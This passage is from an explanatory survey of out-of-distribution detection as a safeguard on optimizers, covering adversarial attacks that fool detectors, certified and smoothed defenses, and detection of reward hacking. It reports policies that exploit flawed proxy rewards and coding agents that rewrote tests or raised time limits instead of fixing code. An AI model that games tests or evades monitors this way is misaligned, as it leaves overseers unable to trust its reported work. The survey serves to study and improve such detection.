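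The condition fails when normal items and outliers overlap. Suppose normal items are spread evenly from 0 to 2, outliers are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and half of all items are outliers. Accepting the shared region from 1 to 2 means accepting half the outliers, and rejecting it means rejecting half the normal items, so the error is at least 25% either way. But the right-hand side of the condition is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on normal items and rejecting everything makes no errors on outliers.

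If ordinary items and outliers do not overlap, fully connected networks can learn to detect outliers in every domain only if the number of possible items is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so meeting it is of little practical help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the impossibility results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

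*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) is more hopeful, but it first strengthens the negative result. If a learner assumes only that outliers and normal items don't overlap, it can't guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every domain, where α is the fraction of outliers. With 10% outliers, that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from accepting everything. Any finite sample fits infinitely many domains, and a learner cautious enough for all of them rejects too many normal items.

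The problem is easier if every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every normal item. The learner can then accept everything within τ of an example. It never accepts an outlier, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all normal items. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that learning is possible without a fixed gap if the density of either group can't change too abruptly. Their general procedure accepts an item only if no domain consistent with the examples would make it an outlier. This is the conservative form of the agree-or-ask test, except that it rejects items instead of asking about them.

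Under these assumptions, the choice of coordinates matters again, because τ is a distance between features. Suppose normal shafts have diameters from 0.3 to 1 and dangerous ones are thinner than 0.2. The gap between the two groups is about 14% of the normal range when measured by diameter but only 0.7% when measured by stiffness, so a learner that uses stiffness would generally need many more examples.

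### Whether learned features are good enough

A detector doesn't have to measure distance in arbitrary coordinates. It can use those learned by a network trained on a large, varied collection. Such networks tend to place items close together when people consider them similar. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst-case theorems don't assume. SCALE's success on far outliers supports this view. Li and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, although features that separate close outliers from normal images improve very slowly with scale.

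However, results change with the representation. In a 2026 comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, switching from a ResNet-50 to a transformer helped Mahalanobis distance but ruined ASH's performance. Describing the features more accurately can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to the features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a spherical one. At every step, the model fit normal images less well but detected outliers better.

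Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, examined whether these changes follow a pattern by varying the network, training method and dataset, and grouping outliers into near, mid and far. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near outliers, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as outliers got farther away. With fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how poorly a compressed version of the features reproduces the original.

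The rankings correlated with how tightly the training features cluster by class, with coefficients between 0.37 and 0.70. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could therefore use eight measurements of a trained classifier to predict a shortlist of good detectors, without any outliers for that classifier. They fitted the predictor on one type of network and tested it on another. The average shortfall from the best available detector was 55–80% smaller with the best detector on each shortlist than with the single strongest detector used every time. An operator would still have to choose a detector from the shortlist.

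The study also offers some evidence that different networks rank distances similarly. It measured the distance between datasets using features from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Three versions of CLIP ranked the datasets similarly on three of the four measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. But the three versions are closely related, and the datasets contained ordinary images. The rankings might be less similar for designs that were not in any network's training data.

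The evidence supports using learned features to detect large departures from ordinary data. It gives much less support for using them to detect small differences, or for assuming that a detector validated on one network will work on another.

### Dangerous properties that the features leave out

No choice of formula or coordinates helps if the features contain no information about the property that matters. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that ordinary training can cause this even when the raw data include the property. Suppose each item has two independent parts, such as a screwdriver's shape x₁ and its alloy x₂, and a network trains on a task y₁ that depends only on shape. The theorem treats training as a search for the features z that minimize

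I(x; z) − βI(z; y₁),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes keeping information, and the second rewards keeping what the task needs. Information about the alloy adds to the penalty and earns nothing, so the best features that suffice for the task satisfy I(x₂; z) = 0. A detector that uses z can only guess about the alloy. Training only on steel screwdrivers would not help, because the task still doesn't require the network to tell steel from anything else.

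Real networks don't compress this perfectly, and the alloy might affect something the task needs, such as the surface finish, so the features may retain some information about it. But a little information isn't enough to identify the alloy reliably. If two alloys are equally common and the features carry 0.1 bits of information about which one a screwdriver contains, Fano's inequality implies that any method of identifying the alloy from the features will be wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%.

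Yang, Yu and Desell illustrate the problem with a network that was trained on unlabeled faces and then had to detect unfamiliar expressions. Its features responded only weakly to the mouth and eyebrows, and detection failed. Common benchmarks can hide such failures because their outliers come from other datasets and differ from normal images in many ways. They therefore propose a harder test that randomly holds out some classes of a single dataset as outliers, so that normal items and outliers are alike in most other respects.

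Designers can respond by measuring more of a physical artifact, as when the robot that misplaced its block was given its own joint positions. But they have to know which measurement to add, and a conservative concept was supposed to spare them from foreseeing each danger. They can't simply record everything, because irrelevant features make a detector worse. An optimizer makes omissions more serious, because it tends to push the variables missing from its proxy to extremes. Designers who overlook a property when they write the proxy may well overlook it again when they choose the detector's features.

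## Whether a detector can be made to hold against an aimed search

Even if the designers record the alloy, the lengths and everything else that matters, the detector's boundary still depends on a finite sample, and a search guided by the detector's score may find an outlier that the detector accepts. Researchers have worked on this problem for years, almost always with images. In the usual test, a search slightly alters an outlier, such as a photograph of a house number, so that the detector classifies it as a normal image.

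A budget limits how much the search can alter an image. Digital images usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the search change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. People barely notice such changes. The altered picture still shows a house number, so the detector should still reject it.

### Training on altered images

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, found that a budget of 1/255 is enough to ruin most ordinary detectors, and proposed a repair called ALOE. It is a version of outlier exposure in which a search first makes each training image as difficult as the budget allows. For a normal image x with class y and a sample outlier x′, the loss is

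max_δ [−log p_y(x + δ)] + λ max_δ′ [−(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ(x′ + δ′)],

where the alterations δ and δ′ stay within the budget. The network therefore has to recognize normal images and stay undecided on outliers even after the worst alterations the search can find.

The table shows AUROC averaged over six outlier datasets, before and after a search altered the test images with a budget of 1/255.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
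|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| ALOE | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

ALOE clearly helped, and on CIFAR-10 it barely reduced performance on unaltered images. But even with an AUROC of 0.91, it accepted 54% of the altered outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, compared with 5% of the unaltered outliers. With a budget of 4/255, its AUROC was 0.76 and it accepted 83% of the altered outliers. ALOE did better on German traffic signs, with an AUROC of 0.99 at 1/255 and 0.90 at 4/255.

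These tests are harsher in one respect than an optimizer's operator would need. The search altered outliers to look normal and also altered normal images to look strange. The operator would not need to guard against the second kind of change, because nobody would be tampering with the human-made examples.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that earlier tests were too easy because some used very small perturbation budgets and others aimed the search at the classifier instead of the detector built on it. A defense called OSAD had an AUROC of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 when the search altered normal images to fool the classifier, but only 0.54 when the search targeted the detector.

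They also proposed ATD, which trains one network to imitate normal images and another to tell the imitations from real ones. The first network imitates the images' features instead of their pixels, because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to generate. The second also trains on real normal images and on photographs of food as sample outliers, both altered by a search. The features come from a classifier already trained to withstand altered images.

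The next table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, averaged over eight outlier datasets. The detector in the first row uses a vision transformer. ATOM, an earlier method, trains on altered outliers but not on altered normal images.

| Detector | Nothing altered | Normal images altered | Outliers altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
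| ATOM | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| ALOE with MSP | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| ATD | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The third column of figures is the relevant one for an optimizer. ATD's 0.86 is far above the rest, even though the search against it ran for 100 steps and most of the others ran for 10. On CIFAR-100, ATD scored 0.74 on altered outliers, hardly better than ATOM's 0.73, and ATOM was better on unaltered images (0.93 to 0.88). So some of ATD's advantage comes from protecting normal images, which a check on an optimizer may not need.

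ATD depends heavily on the features from its robust classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced that classifier with an ordinary one, AUROC fell to 0.71 on unaltered images and to 0.03 when both kinds of image were altered. ATD also did much better against a search that had no access to it. Its AUROC was at least 0.87 when both kinds of image were altered to fool a different detector, compared with 0.69 when they were altered to fool ATD itself.

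### Outliers that change in more natural ways

Small changes to pixels are only one way for outliers to vary. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, let a search vary outliers in three other ways:

- It could rotate, shift, resize or slant an image.
- It could adjust brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- It could create a new image with a generative network trained on the outlier dataset.

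The search had access only to the detector's score and kept the image with the most normal score. For comparison, Yoon and colleagues also ran a search that made small pixel changes, with a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

The eleven detectors tested each had an AUROC above 0.93 at separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers. The table shows four of them, with house numbers as the outliers.

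| Detector | Unaltered | Small pixel changes | Geometry | Color | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| ATOM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| CSI | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

These detectors performed about equally well on the unaltered images. ATOM withstood small pixel changes almost perfectly but did no better than outlier exposure on generated images. CSI, which learns by comparing transformed copies of its training images, showed nearly the opposite pattern. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it handled changes in geometry and color well because it had trained on similar transformations. CSI did well on generated house numbers but not on generated faces, where it scored 0.48 and ATOM scored 0.77.

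A detector can also score well on average while the search still finds something to exploit. Yoon and colleagues recorded where the most normal-looking generated image ranked among 10,000 normal ones. CSI did best on house numbers, but the generated image still looked more normal than about 3,100 of the normal ones. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, CSI and the other ten detectors would all have let such an image through. This fits the selection argument, since a search needs only one success.

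Images that fooled one detector often fooled others of similar design, but outlier exposure and CSI caught most of each other's worst cases. Using two very different detectors together might therefore block many outputs that one alone would accept. A search that receives both scores could still look for an image that passes both, and these experiments don't show how often it would succeed.

### Smoothing the score

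ALOE and ATD require new training, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, describes a recent method, ROSS, that doesn't require it. ROSS makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, scores each copy with an ordinary detector, and takes the median score. An alteration to the image can change the median only if it affects the scores of most of the copies.

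ROSS also rewards images whose scores vary little. High scores mean "normal" here. If S is the median score, M measures the spread of the 25 scores, and T is the score that 95% of normal images exceed, then

ROSS score = min(S, T) + max(0, S − T) × (1 + λ/M).

With T = 0.6 and λ = 0.05, an image with a median of 0.9 and a spread of 0.05 scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. If its spread is 0.01, it scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. An image with a median of 0.5, which is below T, scores 0.5 however stable it is. Stability doesn't raise scores below T because some very strange images have low but stable scores.

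The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for outliers altered to look normal. The fDBD detector estimates how close an image's features are to the boundary between two classes.

| Detector | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| fDBD | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| MSP with ROSS | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

An AUROC of 0.04 means that MSP rates an altered outlier as more normal than a normal image about 96% of the time, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing the score would not fix this. It would raise the AUROC to 0.96 on these images but lower it from 0.91 to 0.09 on ordinary outliers, and a new search could target the reversed score.

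Smoothing removes most of this harm but leaves little useful detection at the largest budget, 8/255. The best result there was 0.59, with fDBD and ROSS, and that detector still accepted 82% of the altered outliers at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, every smoothed detector scored below 0.5. ATD scored 0.86 in 2022, but the results are not directly comparable because the two studies used different networks and outlier datasets, and ATD started from a network trained to withstand alterations. Stoica and colleagues themselves say that methods that train on altered images may still be preferable against stronger attacks.

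Noise also hides differences that the detector needs. With a base score called GEN, Stoica and colleagues measured the tradeoff on CIFAR-10:

| Noise level | AUROC, unaltered | FPR95, unaltered | AUROC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 32% | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 36% | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 82% | 0.50 |

They chose a noise level of 0.1 and call the loss on unaltered images minimal. But someone checking outputs would accept 46% of ordinary outliers at this level, compared with 32% at the lightest noise. The extra computing time is small by comparison, about 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6, because a graphics processor can score all the copies together.

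Stability also may not be a reliable sign of normality. On unaltered images, the spread of the scores alone had an AUROC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10, but 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.38 on ImageNet. On the last two datasets, outliers tended to have more stable scores than normal images, the reverse of what the method assumes. The improvement on CIFAR-100 probably comes mostly from the median.

The search in the main tests targeted the original score, not the smoothed one. Stoica and colleagues argue that the original score gives the search a more precise direction. When they ran a search that accounted for the smoothing, it was weaker, leaving AUROC about three points higher. But they report this test only on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies instead of 25. It is reassuring evidence that the results are real, though it doesn't show what would happen at 8/255. Any such experiment gives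 only an upper limit on a detector's robustness, since a better search may exist.

### Detectors with a proof

A certificate is a calculation that covers every permitted change to an input at once, so there is no need to search for a change that fools the detector. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) built certified detectors with interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each unit in a network can take.

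For example, suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.1 to 0.3. The highest result is 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9, and the lowest is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9. The next layer uses these limits as its inputs, and so on up to the class scores. The true result always falls within the limits, but they are often too wide, because the calculation uses each input's worst value separately for every unit, even when no single image could produce all those values together.

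The result is an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image that can be made from a given outlier within the budget. Training lowers this limit on sample outliers. In one of the paper's examples, no change of up to 0.01 per color value can raise the confidence for a photograph of a chimpanzee above 22.7%. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

Computing AUROC with each outlier's confidence set to its upper limit gives a guaranteed AUROC, and no search within the budget can push the detector's AUROC on those test images below it. Each percentage in the table is the share of sample outliers for which training minimized this upper limit.

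| Normal images | Outliers | Budget | AUROC, unaltered | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The guarantee is almost perfect when normal images and outliers look very different, but weak when they look alike. On CIFAR-10 the budget is less than a third of 8/255, and obtaining a guarantee slightly better than guessing lowered ordinary AUROC by 0.16. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that the sample outliers included pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on normal images. Even the guaranteed AUROC of 0.42 on CIFAR-100 outliers is better than that of outlier exposure, which a search reduced to 0.11. Handwritten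 letters are an exception, because outlier exposure kept an AUROC of 0.51 when a search altered them, though without any guarantee.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, improved the design. Interval limits become too loose in deep networks, so the earlier classifiers had to be fairly shallow. The new method certifies only a second, simpler network, which estimates the probability q(x) that an image is normal at all. An ordinary classifier of any depth supplies the class probabilities, and the combined output is

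p(y|x) = q(x) · p_class(y|x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

If q can't exceed 0.2 within the budget and there are ten classes, the combined confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, even if a search makes the ordinary classifier completely certain.

The second network also addresses the growth of confidence far from the data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and the units that feed it never output negative numbers, so strong activations can only make an image look less normal. Meinke and colleagues prove that this design avoids the problem that Hein and colleagues found in ReLU networks. They also show why a proof is useful by breaking two earlier defenses with searches better adapted to those defenses.

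But the proof covers only images that differ by at most 0.01 per color value from an outlier that someone has checked. When Yoon and colleagues tested the 2020 detector with house numbers as the outliers, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.57 under geometric changes such as rotation and to 0.52 on generated images. The proof remained valid, because a rotated picture usually differs from the original by far more than that limit.

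### Abstaining on a whole batch

A different kind of proof places no limit on how far a test item may be from the examples. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider a learner with n labeled examples and a class C of candidate rules that includes the true one. An adversary who knows the examples, the true rule and the learning algorithm supplies a batch of n test items. The learner sees the whole unlabeled batch before deciding which items to label and which to abstain on.

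Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h that fits the labeled examples.
2. Look for another rule in C that also fits the examples but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch.
3. Abstain on every item where the two rules disagree, then repeat with the remaining items.
4. Stop when no such rule is left, and label the remaining items with h.

When the algorithm stops, h mislabels at most a share ε of the batch among the remaining items. Otherwise the true rule, which is in C and fits the examples, would be a rule of the kind described in step 2, and the algorithm would have continued. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

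This is a relaxed version of the agree-or-ask test. It tolerates disagreement about a few items but not about many, so it has to ask less often. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of mislabeled items in the batch and the share of genuine new items (from the same source as the examples) on which the algorithm abstains are both at most

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For upright rectangles of handle and blade length, d is 4. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 11% for 10,000 examples and 1.3% for a million.

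The learner has to see the whole test batch because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier for eight lowercase handwritten letters. Half of one test batch consisted of slightly altered copies of images that the classifier had already got wrong. SelectiveNet, which decides whether to abstain on each image separately, got the copies wrong. A simple version of their own method trained a second classifier to distinguish the test batch from the training examples, and abstained on images that clearly came from the test batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rarely abstained on normal letters. SelectiveNet did well when the unusual half consisted of capital letters, which can be recognized as unusual individually.

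An optimizer's operator could supply such a batch by running the search many times. The guarantee would still be hard to use. It requires the true rule to be among the candidates, as KWIK learning does. If even the best candidate is wrong 1% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and unnecessary abstentions both stay below about 3.5%. The algorithm also has to find the best-fitting rule in C, which may take too much computation.

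A more serious problem is that the theorem limits abstentions only on items like the examples. For other items, the limit rises with the difference between their distribution and that of the examples, and it reaches 100% when the two don't overlap. If every design from the optimizer is off-support, a detector could abstain on all of them and still satisfy the theorem.

The limit on errors is also a share of the batch, so at 1.3%, a batch of a million designs could contain about 13,000 mislabeled ones. If the operator builds the highest-scoring design that the algorithm labeled good, it might be one of those 13,000. The guarantee suits an operator who will use many designs and can tolerate a few bad ones, but not one who will use only the highest-scoring one.

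Goldwasser and colleagues extend the result to future items from the same source as the batch, to some kinds of noisy labels, and to a version that selects items without using labels. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) continues this work and notes that its algorithms aren't robust to small alterations but may abstain on altered items instead of mislabeling them.

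### When the search can build anything

Most of these experiments confine the search to tiny changes around an existing outlier, but an optimizer has no such limit. Allowing larger changes can only help a search aimed at the detector, because everything it could find with small changes is still available. The results at 8/255 therefore overstate how well the detector would hold against such a search. Yoon and colleagues make the related point that the small-change region is too small to cover the possible outliers.

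But the search in these experiments also has a freedom that an optimizer may lack, because it can adjust all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image without changing what the picture shows. If a detector instead measures a screwdriver's lengths, weight and alloy, the screwdriver can look normal only if those properties are normal, which removes at least some of what was strange about it. The change may also make the screwdriver more expensive, in which case a search for cheap screwdrivers would have to accept a lower score.

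Restricting the kinds of changes the search could make improved detection in tests by Yoon and colleagues. SNGP, a classifier designed to become less certain as inputs get farther from its training data, had an AUROC of 0.10 on house numbers after small pixel changes. Its AUROC was 0.76 when the search could change only geometry and 0.89 when it could change only color, although those changes were often far more visible.

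How closely an optimizer resembles the search in these experiments therefore depends on what it makes. If it designs a simple tool with a few measured properties, it has little room to satisfy a detector without actually making the tool more ordinary. Code is probably closer to the image case, because a programmer can rename variables, reorder steps and add unused lines without changing what the program does.

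## Whether detectors notice the results of a search aimed only at a score

The searches in those robustness tests were all designed to fool a detector. An optimizer that maximizes only its proxy has no such objective, so its reward hacks might look strange enough for an ordinary detector to flag. Evidence on this comes from simulated control tasks, the plans of software agents and the answers of language models. It is more limited than the evidence for images, partly because a test needs real reward hacks and a reliable way to label them.

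### Networks that exploit a flawed proxy

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of reward hacking. Its networks were tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But it tested detectors on hacks that arose in training, whereas many later studies plant the errors.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" tests nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and dosing insulin. For each proxy, it trains networks of increasing size, the largest at least 100 times as big as the smallest, and measures the true reward.

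| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost weighted too lightly | no | no |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
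| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | no | no |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | yes | no |

Larger networks got a lower true reward with five of the nine proxies. With four of those, the reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, and the networks' behavior changed as well.

In one of the four, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the network controls some of them. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered the ones on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

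A designer who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had no warning of this change. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two in most cases, including some in which the network hacked the proxy. The correlation was negative only in the merging example.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

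Pan and colleagues then asked whether a detector could pick out the bad policies without access to the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, contains 74 policies for the traffic and pandemic tasks. One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The detector is given a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked and found acceptable. No policy was trained against a detector, so the benchmark tests detection when the search ignores the detector.

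Their detectors work in four steps:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, 5 times for traffic and 32 times for the pandemic.
2. At regular intervals, take the situation the policy has reached and compute how likely it is to take each action there. Do the same for the trusted policy in that situation.
3. Measure the distance between the two distributions.
4. Combine the distances into one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

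For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, the distances are

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½D_KL(P‖M) + ½D_KL(Q‖M),

Hellinger distance = ½ Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The choice between mean and range can matter a lot. Suppose that on one day the trusted policy would keep the current restrictions with probability 0.9 and tighten them with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy has these probabilities reversed. The Hellinger distance is 0.4. If the policies disagree like this on 5 days out of 200 and agree on the rest, the mean is only 0.01, but the range is 0.4.

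The table gives the AUROC of three detectors.

| Task and proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, terms misweighted | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed near the merge only | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed for commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, terms misweighted | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
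| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Each detector did well on some rows and scored below 0.60 on at least one. Using the best detector for each row would give an average of 0.81, but an operator would need labels to know which one to use. In the pandemic task, the larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. If they differed mainly on a few decisive days, that would explain why the range worked so much better than the means.

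In the third row, the merging example, both means were close to chance level, even though a car that stays on the ramp forever sounds easy to spot. The trusted policy for this row was a network with only four hidden units, so the acceptable policies may have differed from it about as much as the problematic ones did.

The samples are also very small. The first row has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.81 means that the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) with recall (the share of bad items that the detector flags):

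F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Flagging all ten policies in the first row would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. None of the three detectors did better than that at any threshold.

The benchmark is harder than an ordinary test of novelty detection in one respect, because the acceptable policies had also trained on flawed proxies. The detector had to separate bad policies from ones that were merely different, which is closer to what an optimizer's operator needs. The results suggest that distance from a trusted policy is useful but unreliable evidence that a policy is bad.

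### Plans whose steps look normal one at a time

Polynomaly's detectors compare actions one at a time, but a plan can go wrong without containing any odd action. In the earlier stock-trading example, the whole series of trades was unusual even though no single trade was. Recent work on software agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps) has therefore looked at whole sequences of actions.

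In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) began with the simplest approach. A language model converted each step of a plan into a list of numbers, and the average of those lists represented the plan. Advani then trained three standard detectors to recognize good plans: a one-class support vector machine; an isolation forest, which scores an item by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest; and a variational autoencoder, which compresses items and flags those it can't rebuild well.

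The main test used 1,000 good plans and 836 plans to which GPT-5 had added one to three wrong steps. One of the altered plans, for looking up new music, closes the music app halfway through.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine, averaged steps | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest, averaged steps | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Variational autoencoder, averaged steps | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
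| Trajectory Guard, steps in order | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as a judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Bad plans made up 46% of this test, so flagging every plan would give a precision of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.63. The one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest did worse than that, so their flags carried almost no information.

Advani blames the averaging. If nine steps score 0 on some feature and the tenth scores 10, the plan's average is 1. Running the detector on each step and keeping the highest score would avoid this dilution, but it still wouldn't account for the order of the steps or whether they suit the task.

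Trajectory Guard, Advani's own detector, reads the steps in order with a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the plan after each step. Training places this summary close to a summary of the plan's task and far from summaries of other tasks. A second network learns to rebuild the plan from the summary. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with only the task comparison, 0.75 with only the rebuilding, and 0.92 with both.

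Advani trained the network only on good plans but used planted errors to set the threshold. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of more than ten, because the summary has a fixed size. On two outside collections of failed runs, it flagged 86% and 92% of runs, but they contain no good runs, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

Some errors show up only in the sequence of steps. If a household robot cleans an object, moves on, and then cleans it again, each step looks correct on its own. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a set of 63,484 runs, half of them normal, to test for such errors. They changed one step of a correct run and had a language model continue from there. The changes fell into three groups: errors that made the task fail, detours and loops that wasted effort, and continuing when the agent should have stopped.

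They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read a whole run, judge whether it was normal, and identify the first wrong step. Its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.70 without this training. It also located and described the error correctly 54% of the time, up from 6%. A larger model without the training did no better than the small one, which suggests that the training examples mattered more than model size.

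To see whether the detector had learned something general, Liu and colleagues trained a version without the household tasks, then tested it on them. Its F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the version trained on them, although it located the error only 38% of the time instead of 53%. But like outlier exposure, the method relies on examples of what can go wrong. The household tasks contained the same three groups of planted errors as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't test the detector on a kind of failure that nobody had thought to plant.

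Comparing several runs seems to help detect reward hacks in particular. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 coding sessions, of which 249 were clean. In some of the hacked sessions, the agent rewrote tests or raised a time limit instead of making the code faster. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them.

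GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models when the study appeared in January 2026, scored 45% at detecting hacked sessions when it judged each session alone and 63% when it judged a group together. The score is F1 averaged over hacked and clean sessions, and random answers on an evenly split set would score about 50%. GPT-5.2 was therefore no better than guessing on single sessions, though later models may do better. The models had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both.

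Deshpande and colleagues also found that detection improved when a group contained more clean sessions. This could be a problem for checking an optimizer, because if a search finds a hack and uses it in nearly every run, the hack becomes the normal behavior in the group. Comparing the runs with human-made plans would avoid this, if such plans exist for similar tasks.

These three studies show that detectors can recognize several kinds of bad plan, and that much of the evidence is in the order of the steps. None of the studies used errors from a search for a high score. Such a search might produce other kinds of errors, or ones that more closely resemble good plans.

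### Over-optimizing a reward model

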